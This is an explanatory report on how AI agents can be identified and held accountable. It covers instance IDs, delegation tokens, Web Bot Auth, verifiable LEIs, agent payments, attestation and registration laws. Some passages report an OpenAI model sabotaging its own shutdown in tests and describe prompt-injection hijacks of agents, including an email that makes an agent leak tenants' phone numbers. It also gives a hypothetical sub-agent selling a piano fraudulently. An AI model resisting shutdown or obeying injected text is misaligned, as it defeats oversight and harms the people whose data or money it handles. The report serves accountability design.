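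Checking for revocation can also reveal what users are doing. On 12 November 2020, Macs around the world became slow to open programs because an Apple server that answered revocation queries was overloaded. People who investigated found that Macs sent these queries unencrypted, so anyone watching the network could tell roughly which developers' programs a person was opening. Apple said it would encrypt the checks and stop logging users' internet addresses.

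### Android developer verification

Android has always required apps to be signed, but developers create their own certificates, which no authority vets. The signature lets a phone confirm that an update comes from the same source as the original app, but doesn't show who that source is. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to register under their real identities, even if they distribute their apps outside its store. The rule applies to certified devices, which include nearly all Android phones sold with Google's apps.

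According to the campaign Keep Android Open, registration requires developers to pay Google a fee, accept its terms, provide government identification, prove that they hold their signing key, and list their apps' identifiers. The fee is $25. Developers prove that they hold the key by signing a test file, so they don't have to hand it over. Google also offers students and hobbyists a free account that requires no identity check and lets them share apps with up to 20 devices.

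The rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Google will extend them worldwide in January 2027, according to Simons (2026, *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). They cover the app stores of Google, Samsung and several other phone makers. Pogorelec (2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*) reported that they will eventually apply however a person installs an app.

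Users can still install apps from unregistered developers through what Google calls the advanced flow, a series of confirmations that includes a 24-hour wait. The delay is meant to counter scams in which a caller pretends to be from the victim's bank and talks them into installing a malicious app during the call. The wait gives the victim time to hang up and ask somebody else.

Google argues that fraudsters whose apps it blocks now return under another name within hours, and that requiring a verified identity each time would make returning slower and more expensive. Registration may also make blocking more precise. Because developers list each app separately, Google could in principle block one app without invalidating everything else signed with the same key, which a Windows certificate authority can't do.

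Keep Android Open replies that people bought their phones believing they could run whatever software they chose, and that developers should not need Google's approval to share an app with friends. The campaign also says the change irrevocably blocks that choice, which is an overstatement as long as the advanced flow and the free accounts exist. But Google sets the terms of both and could tighten them later, and many people will give up on an app that takes a day to install.

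Developers who need anonymity have a stronger objection. Somebody who writes an app that helps protesters avoid the police would have to give Google their legal name, which a court or government could demand. Governments do put pressure on app stores. In October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of American immigration officers, from its store after the Justice Department asked it to. Registration would give a government similar leverage over Android apps that have never been in Google's store.

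The history of code signing on Windows also gives reason to doubt how much registration will do against organised crime. Fox Tempest used false identities to open hundreds of accounts at a company that checked identities, and its customers could afford what it charged. Small-time fraudsters may find a verified identity too expensive, so the benefit of registration depends on how much of the fraud they commit.

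There is little evidence on this yet, because the rules are barely two months old. Google could compare fraud in the first four countries with fraud elsewhere before it extends the rules, but the comparison would be rough because Google chose those countries for their already serious problem with fraudulent apps, and criminals have known the starting date for more than a year.

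## What an agent's identifier should refer to

A code signature covers one fixed file and a car keeps the same VIN for life, but an AI agent is less stable. Its operator can copy it to a second server, fork it into two versions that run separately, merge it with another agent, replace its model, or end it after a few seconds. Anyone who assigns identifiers to agents has to decide which of these changes produces a new agent.

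### Six things an identifier could name

Suppose a letting agency runs an agent that answers tenants' emails and books repairs for a landlord. The agent's identifier could refer to the model, the product the agency bought, the running instance, a secret key the agent holds, the agency as operator, or the landlord as principal.

After a storm, the agency copies the agent to a second server to cope with the emails. Both copies use the same model as thousands of agents that belong to other people, so nobody could tell them apart by an identifier for the model. That identifier would still help people find the agents that need attention if the model had a defect.

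The copies also share a key unless the agency gives each its own, so a signature can't show which copy signed. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) describes how copying an agent's files to two servers leaves both copies with the same identifier, and neither can safely act as the only one. In the agency's case, each copy might book a roofer. One remedy is a lease that lets only one copy at a time act under the shared identifier.

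When the provider replaces the model on Tuesday, the model's identifier changes, but the agency's and the landlord's stay the same. Whether it is still the same instance is a matter of convention. Philosophers face a similar problem when they ask which part of a chatbot could be a mind. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that one view counts a conversation that switches models midway as several individuals, while David Chalmers's alternative counts it as one, because each model takes over the conversation from the last. A registrar can leave that debate open, but needs a rule that everyone applies and a record of each change.

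Some designs deliberately change an agent's identifier when its code or model changes. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes using the program file as the identity, so that an agent with altered code fails the check. Otsuka and colleagues describe a framework that puts a hash of the model into the identifier. Both would expose a secret substitution, but every routine update would also produce a new identity. *Agent Identity URI Scheme* (2026) points out that once identifiers change, old logs become ambiguous, because an auditor can't tell whether two entries concern the same agent. To resolve this, the operator would have to publish a link from each version to the next.

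On Wednesday one copy obeys instructions that a stranger hid in an email and starts sending out tenants' phone numbers. To stop that copy and keep the other one working, the agency needs an identifier for the instance or a separate key for each copy. But some instances are short-lived. If the agent starts a helper to look up a plumber and the helper ends two seconds later, its identifier can't be traced back to the agent unless somebody has recorded which agent started it.

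| Identifier refers to | Separates two copies | Survives a new model | Leads to a responsible person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | No | No | Only to its developer |
| Product | No | Usually | Only to the provider |
| Instance | Yes | Depends on the rule | Only with a recorded link |
| Key | If each copy has its own | Yes | Only if someone has certified the holder |
| Operator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Principal | No | Yes | Yes |

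No single option in the table does all three jobs, so designers combine options. Services today often see only a client ID, which labels the program connecting to them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an OpenID Foundation paper, calls this label uninformative and suggests adding the agent's model, provider and version to it. For an agent that acts directly for a user, the paper suggests deriving the agent's identity from the user's login session instead.

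### An identifier for each instance

*IDs for AI Systems*, the 2024 paper by Chan, Kolt and colleagues, was the first full proposal for identifying instances. They define an instance as one user's history of interaction with a system, roughly a single chat session. An instance's identifier has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. The ID also contains or links to "attributes", meaning any other information that might help someone decide how to deal with the instance. These could include the system's documentation, past incidents, its instructions, and the instances it created or that created it.

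The paper also has rules for awkward cases. A conversation that a user saves and reloads keeps its ID. If the user goes back, gets a different answer and continues both versions, each version becomes a separate instance with a link to their common ancestor. When software combines several instances, the result is a new instance linked to each of them. If a customer fine-tunes a model, the new version gets its own system identifier, linked to the original model's.

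The links matter most when one agent creates others. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to run telephone scams, and the agent starts sub-agents, possibly at several AI companies. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID along with its calls. After victims complain, police follow the links up to the first agent and its user. Chan, Kolt and colleagues admit that police could probably trace them through internet providers' records too, so the IDs might only save time.

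The company that runs the system would issue the IDs. Banks, telephone companies and other services would ask for them, and governments could require this for large payments. A service that receives an ID has to know that nobody altered it, that the named company issued it, and that it belongs to the instance presenting it. Encryption and signatures establish the first two. The last is harder, because an attacker could attach somebody else's genuine ID to his own agent. To prevent this, the issuer would have to bind the ID to each thing the instance sends.

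Chan, Kolt and colleagues concede several weaknesses. People who run agents on their own computers have no company to issue an ID. A company also can't see when a customer combines two of its instances in the customer's own software. Anyone can break the link to an ancestor by pasting an old conversation into a new chat, and a company could catch this only by comparing what its users type, which is invasive. The information attached to an ID may be out of date. OpenAI, for example, released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card that documents the model's safety. Users could lend their IDs, and businesses could use the IDs to rank people. If most agents dealt only with others that carry IDs, everyone else would have little choice but to accept these drawbacks. The paper therefore recommends only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people.

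In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan, Wei and colleagues separated three functions that the 2024 paper had combined. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company, certification vouches for the agent's properties, and the agent ID identifies the instance and can include the other two. A service could then learn that somebody is accountable for an agent without learning the agent's history. The 2025 paper also counts an instance's tools and memory as part of it, which the 2024 working definition did not.

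A single chat session is a poor unit for identifying an agent that remembers work from earlier sessions. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) argues that an agent should remain recognisable when its session, software environment or network address changes. It warns that giving identifiers to short-lived instances could add needless complexity and create privacy problems.

### Counting agents so that the law can deter them

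In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel and colleagues call for "thick" identity as well as "thin" identity, which links an AI to a principal. Thick identity sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals, so that the law can deter the AIs themselves.

Their argument starts from the limits of suing an agent's principal, who may be abroad, dead or bankrupt. More importantly, even a careful owner can't foresee or watch everything an agent does, since the point of having an agent is not having to watch it. They compare this to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. If the law could punish only Walmart, it would do little to deter the employee.

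A penalty deters only if it falls on the right unit. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Punishing Anna for Betty's offense achieves nothing if Betty doesn't care about Anna. If each twin cares as much about the other's welfare as her own, the law has to punish both. By the same reasoning, copies of an AI that share goals should count as one agent, and copies with rival goals as several.

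Nobody can yet read an AI's goals reliably enough to do this sorting. Two instances may behave alike while pursuing different ends, and agents built on different companies' models may work towards the same one. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more often when their instructions said that this was the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies, but the evidence is weak because a more dramatic prompt can change a model's behaviour for other reasons.

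To avoid counting AIs, they propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which people would own and AIs would run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name, and a public register would list its owners and its public keys. An AI manager would hold the main key and give other AIs tokens with narrower powers. In the home-network story, one of the seventeen copies might get a token to inspect settings without changing them, and another a token to spend up to $100. Anything an AI did with a valid key or token would count as the A-corp's act, even if a sub-agent had exceeded its role.

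A manager that gave a broad token to an AI with different goals would put the A-corp's money at risk, so Arbel and colleagues expect managers to share broad powers only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money and close. Over time, the surviving A-corps would behave like single agents with stable goals, without anyone having to inspect their internal workings.

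Arbel and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that software has no desires to frustrate. They reply that a system that pursues goals will protect the money it needs for them, whatever it feels. The second is that a hostile AI could behave well until its A-corp was rich enough to do harm. They reply that courts can seize assets held openly. That helps only if a court acts early enough. The third is that A-corps could come to own much of the economy, and they reply that governments could then tax them.

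A more practical difficulty is that the threat of losing money deters only an A-corp that has money. Its owners would normally risk no more than their stake, so a swindler could put in $100, defraud a few hundred people and lose only the $100. Courts can hold owners personally liable when a company has too little capital, but that puts the liability back on the human owner. The rule that a valid token settles who acted would also be harsh on owners whose keys are stolen, which is a common problem in code signing.

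Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) doubt that legal personhood is necessary, because existing law on negligence, property and companies can already make people answer for their agents. They add that personhood could help people shift their own liability onto an agent. Even so, Argentina's Congress was considering a personhood bill from President Javier Milei in August 2026, and Delaware had introduced a similar proposal in July. The keys and tokens don't depend on such laws, since an ordinary company could hold the main key and issue the tokens.

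### Recording an agent's family tree

Hadfield and colleagues reported on a workshop where 25 people from universities, AI companies, standards bodies and regulators designed an ID system for agents. Each agent would register with a third party, which would link it to a principal and keep a profile of its models, provider and permissions. The system would also have to track the agent's ancestry and authorisations as it was forked, cloned or merged, whether it lasted 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

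An agent that exists for 20 milliseconds could not wait for a central register to answer. Arbel and colleagues expect a check against their register to take 100 to 300 milliseconds. The parent agent would probably have to give each child agent a short signed statement, which a service could check without contacting the register.

Merges are harder to handle than forks. After a fork, both versions have the same parent and, at least initially, the same principal. If two people's agents merge, the new agent has two parents and perhaps two principals. Chan, Kolt and colleagues would link it to both parents, but neither their paper nor the workshop proposal settles which principal is responsible for what it does. The principals could agree on this before the merge and put their agreement in the record.

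### Forty sub-agents and a piano

Suppose Maria is selling the contents of her late father's house. Her AI assistant starts 40 sub-agents to sell them on an online marketplace, 30 running on one company's model and 10 on a cheaper one. Without Maria's knowledge, sub-agent 34, which runs on the cheaper model, sells the same piano to five buyers and takes their money. What happens next depends on what the marketplace can see.

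| What the marketplace can see | A ban stops | The buyers can sue | An investigator can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key for all 41 agents, certified as Maria's | All 41 | Maria | All 41 agents' actions mixed together |
| 41 keys with no links | Number 34 | Nobody, until they find Maria some other way | Number 34's actions |
| 41 keys linked to the assistant and Maria | Number 34, or all 41 | Maria | Number 34's actions and how it started |
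| Maria's registration only | Maria and all her agents | Maria | Whatever records Maria's assistant kept |

If they all share one key, the marketplace can't stop number 34 without also stopping the 39 honest sellers and the assistant. If Maria's only record is the marketplace's log, she may not be able to tell which sub-agent was responsible either.

Separate, unlinked keys allow a precise ban but an ineffective one, because the assistant can instantly create a 42nd key and list the piano again. A ban works only if the identifier is hard to replace, as Maria's legal identity is unless she finds a straw principal.

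With links, the marketplace can start by blocking number 34 and extend the ban to the whole family if the piano reappears. If the links also record each agent's model, an investigator can check whether the other nine sub-agents on the cheaper model did the same thing.

The table shows whom the buyers could sue, not whether they would win. They would probably have a better chance with a claim for breach of contract than one for fraud, which normally requires an intention to deceive. If Maria had set up an A-corp, they would sue it instead, and she would usually lose only what she had put into it.

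### Is the principal enough?

The buyers can sue Maria in every row where somebody has recorded her name, however many keys her agents hold. Lawyers could reasonably conclude that only the principal needs identifying. Arbel and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who holds that the key question is how the law allocates rights and duties among human beings. British number plates work this way, because they identify a car's keeper, and the law makes the keeper say who was driving. A legislature could likewise require principals to keep logs and say which of their agents took a given action. Using fewer identifiers would also mean collecting less information about people who have done nothing wrong.

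This argument works well for lawsuits, where there is time for the principal to answer. It is weaker when a platform has to stop an agent that is still doing damage. A company might run 10,000 customer-service agents, and an attacker might hijack one of them. If the platform can block only the whole company, it may hesitate and let the hijacked agent keep operating. Chan, Wei and colleagues expect instance IDs to let services act against only the agents causing harm.

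Investigators also need to tell agents apart. *AGTP-IDENTIFIERS* (2026), a draft internet standard, expects incident responders to identify both the agent that acted and the accountable human. Hadfield and colleagues note that investigators eventually traced the agents in the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI. That established who was responsible, but an identifier that named only OpenAI would not have shown which of the company's agents took part.

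Instance identifiers are reliable only if whoever assigns them does so honestly. A marketplace can't tell whether two numbers belong to two agents or to one agent whose operator keeps renumbering it. Instance identifiers are therefore most useful after a malfunction or a hijacking, when the operator also wants to find the faulty agent. The link to the principal matters more in cases of deliberate fraud.

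Most organisations could not supply reliable instance numbers today. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% treated their agents as separate identities. A public register could list only principals, while operators and services keep the instance numbers and parent links in their own logs for as long as an investigation might need them.

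## How an agent can prove who stands behind it

Suppose Amir asks an AI agent to buy him a plane ticket from Manchester to Lisbon on 14 May for no more than £180. Wayfare, an invented company, provides the agent and runs it on its own servers. The airline wants to know whose software is using its website and whether Amir agreed to the purchase. His bank wants to know that a thief isn't spending his money. One signature can't prove all of this, so a fully documented purchase would involve at least four signatures, made with different keys.

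| What someone signs | Whose key | What the receiver checks |
|---|---|---|
| The limits Amir has set for the agent | The service where Amir logs in | The airline checks that the booking is within the limits and that they haven't expired |
| The agent's request to the airline's website | Wayfare | The airline checks the signature against a public key on Wayfare's website |
| A statement that Wayfare is a registered company | An accredited issuer | The airline checks the issuer's accreditation and whether anyone has revoked the statement |
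| The flight and its price | Amir's phone | The bank checks the key, the amount and the card |

Different organisations are developing these pieces, and some are much closer to everyday use than others.

### What Amir allows the agent to do

Amir could give the agent his airline password, but then it could do anything he can do on the site until he changed the password. OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the "allow" buttons that connect one app to another, uses a token instead, which lets a program do certain things until a certain time. Many tokens don't show whether the user or the software is acting, however. South and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They proposed one token that identifies the user, one that describes the agent, and a delegation token that refers to both and sets limits. In simplified form, Amir's delegation token might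 look like this:

```
From:       Amir (account at login.example)
To:         Wayfare's agent, public key A7
May:        buy one economy ticket, Manchester to Lisbon, 14 May
Limit:      £180
Valid:      3 March, 10:00 to 18:00
Signature:  made with the key of login.example
```

Amir's login service signs the token in this example because most people have no signing key of their own. When the agent makes a booking, the airline checks that signature and compares the flight and price with the limits. It also asks the agent to sign a random number with the secret half of key A7, which stops a thief who has copied only the token.

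The agent may start a helper to compare fares. Otsuka and colleagues describe the usual safeguard, a rule that anyone who passes on authority may narrow it but not widen it. The helper's token might let it search for flights but not buy one. OAuth 2.0 works well for a single handover of authority, but no deployed standard lets an airline check a chain of several.

Narrowing each token doesn't limit total spending, though. If the agent gives two helpers a £180 token each and they book with different airlines, Amir could pay £360 while each airline sees a purchase within the limit. Only a party that sees both payments, such as his bank, can enforce a limit on the total.

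The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, proposes tokens that name both the user and the agent, so that logs don't record the agent's actions as the user's own. When a request needs the user's consent, the foundation's 2025 paper relies on a method that asks for it through a separate channel, such as a phone. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with agents, because a person has to answer every request.

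### How the airline recognises Wayfare's agent

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for signing the requests that automated software sends to websites. Meunier and Major (2026) specify it in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. When Wayfare's agent asks for the airline's Lisbon flights, it adds three lines to an ordinary web request. The example below shortens them:

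```
GET /flights/manchester-lisbon
Host:             airline.example
Signature-Agent:  wayfare.example
Signature-Input:  covers Host and Signature-Agent;
                  created 10:02:00, expires 10:03:00;
                  key NFcW…; tag web-bot-auth
Signature:        gHzp…
```

The airline then takes these steps:

1. It reads Wayfare's web address and downloads a list of public keys from a fixed location on that site. It keeps a copy for later requests.
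2. It finds the key that the request names.
3. It checks the signature against that key and the parts of the request that the signature covers.
4. It checks that the signature has not expired.

The airline must also record which site each key came from. Otherwise an attacker could publish a key on their own site, wait for the airline to store it, and then use it to sign a request that names Wayfare. The airline would find the key among those it had stored, accept the signature and attribute the request to Wayfare, which would have no way of noticing.

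A valid signature proves only that somebody with a key from Wayfare's website signed the message. It doesn't prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is honest or whether Amir authorised the request. Anyone can buy a web address, publish keys there without the vetting that code-signing authorities do, and abandon the address after a fraud. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

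The signature in the example also covers only the two web addresses, though Wayfare could include more. Somebody who intercepted the request could therefore reuse the signature for any other page of the airline's site until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, suggests about one minute because it doesn't check for reuse. When the agent makes the booking, the passenger's name and the price would normally travel in the body of the request, which the signature protects only if Wayfare adds a hash of the body.

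The protocol has no way to revoke a key. If a thief copies Wayfare's key, Wayfare can only remove the key from its list, and each website may keep accepting it until the website next downloads the list. In the draft's example, websites may keep a list for a day.

### Which company holds the key

The airline now knows a web address, but it may not know which company to hold responsible. A verifiable credential, which is a signed statement in a standard format, can supply the company's name. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parties involved. An issuer signs the credential, a holder keeps and presents it, and a verifier checks it. The verifier doesn't have to contact the issuer, except perhaps to ask whether the credential has been revoked.

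For companies, the issuer can build on the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code. Financial regulators introduced it after the 2008 crisis, when they had struggled to work out which companies owed money to whom. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees these codes and has created a signed version, the verifiable LEI. GLEIF accredits issuers, and the issuers check companies and sign their credentials:

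```
Issuer:     accredited by GLEIF
About:      Wayfare Ltd, LEI (20 characters)
Statement:  Wayfare Ltd controls public key W3
Signature:  made with the issuer's key
```

Wayfare could then use W3 to sign a further statement, for instance that the agent with key A7 may book flights for its customers until 31 December. The airline would check each signature in the chain from GLEIF to the issuer, to Wayfare and to the agent. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports that a paper GLEIF published in September 2026 presents checkable company identity as critical to payments by agents.

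If Amir's employer had sent the agent, the airline could use a verifiable LEI to identify the principal. Amir is travelling privately and has no LEI, so the credential identifies only Wayfare. The airline still depends on his login service to know who he is.

### Registers on a blockchain

Ramil and colleagues argue that central issuers work poorly for agents, because people can copy and retire agents very quickly on platforms that don't trust one another. They prefer decentralised identifiers, which an agent's owner creates from a public key without anyone's permission.

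ERC-8004, which developers working with the Ethereum blockchain proposed in August 2025, puts such identifiers in public registers. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so no single one can quietly alter it. An entry might look like this:

```
Agent number:  2217
Owner:         whoever controls account 0x71…
Details:       link to a file with the agent's name and services
```

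Separate registers hold ratings from other users and the results of outside checks. The airline could confirm that Wayfare's account controls entry 2217 and look up its ratings, but it would not learn the owner's legal name, because nobody verifies it. An owner could also open many accounts and use them to praise his own agent. For a passenger who wants a refund, this system is less useful than a company register, though it may be enough for two programs trading small amounts.

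### Paying for the ticket

Amir doesn't have to give the agent his card number. Card networks can issue a substitute number that works only under certain conditions, such as for one agent and up to a maximum amount, and match it to the real card when the bank approves the payment. Mastercard's Agent Pay uses these substitute numbers. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol relies on signed web requests, with a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.

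Rijo reports that Cloudflare worked with both card companies in October 2025 to build these schemes on the same foundation as Web Bot Auth. Mastercard and the Dutch bank Rabobank later completed the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands.

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, also records the buyer's approval. The airline signs its offer, and Amir's phone signs it too after he unlocks the key with his fingerprint:

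```
Pay:        £164 to the airline
For:        one seat, Manchester to Lisbon, 14 May, 06:10, no refund
Card:       substitute number, for Wayfare's agent only
Signature:  made with the key in Amir's phone
```

The bank checks that the key belongs to Amir's phone, that the airline is asking for the same amount, and that the substitute number allows the payment. If Amir wants the agent to buy a ticket while he sleeps, he can sign his limits in advance instead. The bank then has proof that he wanted a ticket for up to £180, but not that he wanted the particular ticket the agent bought.

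### Which of these are standards

| Building block | Who is responsible | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and the general method for signing web messages | IETF | Published in 2012 and 2024 |
| Verifiable credentials and decentralised identifiers | W3C, the web's standards body | Finished standards |
| Web Bot Auth | IETF working group | Draft, already in use |
| Verifiable LEI | GLEIF | In operation |
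| Visa's and Mastercard's agent schemes | The card companies | Private rules, in use |
| ERC-8004 | Ethereum developers | Proposal, already in use |

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and many people have submitted drafts about agents. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier and Major, 2026), an earlier version of Web Bot Auth, carried a notice that it had no formal standing and that the IETF did not endorse it. The IETF approved a working group on the subject in October 2025, and the group adopted the protocol on 1 September 2026. For about ten months before that, the group had no documents of its own, although companies were already using the protocol. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text. The text still needs the IETF's approval, and the group may change it a lot before then.

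*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) is a draft without that status. It would identify each agent and its accountable owner, and have the agent's record of every action include a hash of the previous record. If Wayfare later deleted the record of Amir's booking, the hash in the next record would no longer match the record before it. Systems that follow the draft are meant to refuse any agent whose identifier they can't look up, but nobody has to follow it. The draft was due to expire on 3 December 2026.

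Other official work is at an early stage. Otsuka and colleagues judged that, as of April 2026, NIST's concept paper on agent identity set out five areas of work but gave no guidance on implementing them. NIST's AI centre had also started an initiative on agent standards in February. Another IETF draft combines existing standards into a design for an agent's full lifecycle, but its security sections were still unfinished. The OpenID Foundation's paper gives recommendations rather than a standard that companies can claim to meet.

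### Who signs and who checks

ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in Staufer and colleagues' index that signed its requests. Other large companies began signing in 2026, but most sign only part of their traffic. Google published instructions for checking its agent's signatures in May, but it calls the feature experimental, signs only some requests and advises websites to keep relying mainly on network addresses. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which companies run their own agents, signs its browser's web traffic with the service's own key. Amazon plans to give customers their own keys, but until then a signature can't show an airline's website which customer's agent is visiting.

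Meta began signing some requests from its personal agent, Muse, around 12 October without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a researcher at the security company DataDome who was still seeing only "a relatively small number" of signed requests from Meta at the end of that month.

Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, and DataDome checks Meta's signatures for its customers. The web host Vercel and the online shop platform Shopify also support the protocol. Cloudflare also recognizes bots through a published list of network addresses or a lookup that links an address to a company's domain. It requires operators to behave well, for example by obeying a site's rules for automated visitors. The number of new bots that operators submit each year has grown about sevenfold since 2023, according to Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators*,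 and the company now checks their claimed method of identification automatically.

The signer isn't always the party directing the agent. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes "signed agents", where an end user directs the agent and the platform running the agent or its browser signs the requests. Meunier and Major allow several signatures on one request, so Wayfare could sign first and a remote browser company could add its own. The second signature would prove that the browser company forwarded Wayfare's request, but not that Wayfare had authorised it to.

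Nobody seems to have published the share of agent traffic that carries a signature. DataDome's *AI Traffic Report Q2 2026* counted 17.7 billion requests from AI agents between April and June, up 45% on the previous quarter, but didn't give a signed share. *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees* (Southern, 2026) reported that Muse sends most of the agent requests that HUMAN Security observes. If Muse sends most agent requests across the web and Meta signs few of them, the signed share is probably well below half. This estimate combines data from two companies, and neither sees the whole web.

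A known agent has good reason to prove its identity. For *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) sent requests to 4,705 popular websites under various names. They found that 21% of sites refused a request naming ChatGPT's page fetcher but served the same page to an otherwise identical request naming the Chrome browser. Only 5.7% refused a bot whose name they could not have known. Sites seem to distrust an unproven famous name more than an unfamiliar one, probably because impostors have more reason to use famous names.

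The researchers then used Anthropic's real fetcher to request 180 pages that had refused their imitation of it. It received 77% of them. Sites blocked it on only 2%, and the fetcher itself declined another 14% because of the sites' rules. The fetcher proved its identity by its network address, not by a signature, and it ran on different software from the imitation, so the result suggests that proof helps but doesn't show how much a signature would. Chen and colleagues expect signatures to matter most for small operators without their own address ranges, though websites would still need to know and trust those operators' names. Cloudflare and Amazon have promoted lists of agents' key directories that a site can import, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*. Such lists would give the people who keep them considerable influence.

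### What valid signatures leave unproven

Suppose Amir signed only his limits, and the agent bought the non-refundable 06:10 flight although he had told it he hated early starts. Every signature is valid and the price is under £180. Otsuka and colleagues list five gaps that no current technology closes, and one is checking whether an action matches what the person meant. Amir could put "departs after 09:00" in the token, but he would have to think of every such condition in advance. Signing the final offer on his phone is more reliable if he reads it.

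The agent may also have read text that influenced its choice. Chen and colleagues found about 70 websites that publish a file with instructions for AI systems on how to describe the site or which of its products to recommend. They tested six openly available models, and each gave answers that matched these instructions more often when it was shown them. Telling the models to treat web text as untrusted did not remove the effect. If a travel site's file contains instructions to recommend the site's own fares, the agent might pick one even though no one has hacked any system.

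An agent that identifies itself can be shown such text as a result. One major news publisher included a bank's sponsored copy in the page it gave visitors with AI names, but not in the page it gave ordinary browsers. This targeting was rare. Chen and colleagues found only four sites that addressed AI systems in text they withheld from browsers, and two of those were offering documentation for coding agents.

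Deliberate attacks can do much more damage. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, reported tests in which it tried to hijack an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by putting malicious text in the agent's data. The best existing attack worked 11% of the time, and a new one designed for this model worked 81% of the time. Newer models resist much better. In November 2025 Anthropic put the success rate of attacks on its Claude Opus 4.5 model in a browser at about 1%. Any agent that is hijacked, however, would still sign its requests correctly.

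A valid signature also can't show that only the rightful holder has the key. In August 2025 attackers stole tokens from Drift, an AI chat product that companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. Salesforce's systems accepted the tokens because they were genuine, and the attackers used them to copy data. Google's security researchers estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. As with code signing, keeping a signing key in secure hardware makes it harder to copy, but an attacker who controls the agent can still use the hardware to sign.

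An ordinary script can also use a signing key, so a signature doesn't prove that an AI model is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) suggests a test that websites could use to check for a model, much as a CAPTCHA checks for a human. The test fills the gaps in a long passage with randomly chosen names and values, then asks a question about it. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens, the small units of text that models process. A spammer could pay for a model to answer the questions, so the test makes junk requests more expensive but doesn't rule them out. For Amir's ticket, the airline probably doesn't care whether a model is involved, as long as somebody answers for the booking.

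An airline might care which model is making the purchase. Ramil and colleagues point out that an operator could register an agent, build up a good reputation and then replace its model with a malicious one. In most designs the credential would still be valid. Substitutions also seem to happen without malice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the versions Meta had published, and 11 gave measurably different answers. Some of the companies may have compressed the model to save money. The method needs many answers from each service, so it wouldn't work on an agent that visits an airline once.

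### Hardware attestation

Some processors can prove which software they are running. When Wayfare starts its agent in a protected part of the chip, the processor hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key the manufacturer built in. The airline checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the one it expects. If the hash covers the model as well as the program around it, Wayfare can't replace the model without changing the hash. The chip can also create the agent's signing key and never release it, which solves part of the copying problem.

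Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, found that confidential computing slowed typical requests to a language model by less than 7%, and barely slowed the largest models. A bigger obstacle is that the operator needs recent server chips or a cloud company that rents them out, which excludes most agents on people's own laptops. Ramil and colleagues left such hardware out of their design to keep it widely compatible, and they check the agent's behaviour over time instead.

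The airline would also need a trustworthy source for the expected hash. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their main models, so an outsider can't examine one and record its hash. An auditor would have to do so inside the company. A new hash would have to be recorded after every update, and an agent that calls another company's model over the internet would need attestation from that company too.

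The protection is weakest against the owner of the machine. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts the signing keys from protected parts of Intel and AMD server processors with equipment costing under $1,000. The attacker has to open the server and attach a device to its memory. A remote attacker can't do that, but Wayfare could do it to its own servers and then forge proofs of which model it was running. If Wayfare rented the servers from a large cloud company, the airline would be relying on that company to keep Wayfare's staff from getting physical access to them.

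## Laws and public registers for AI agents

Wayfare, the fictional company whose agent booked Amir's flight, signed its requests by choice. Most countries have no law that would have required it to sign them or to list the agent in a public register. Several governments are taking different approaches to this. Estonia plans to give people a code for their agent. China has begun issuing identity codes under a non-binding standard. A US Senate bill would register the companies that provide agents. The European Union's AI Act requires registration for certain uses of AI, whether or not an agent is involved.

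### Estonia's agent code

Every Estonian resident has an 11-digit personal code, which is not secret, and most carry a state ID card with two secret keys. One key logs the holder in to services and the other signs documents, and each needs its own PIN. Mobile-ID and Smart-ID do the same job on a phone. None of them shows whether the holder or the holder's software is acting.

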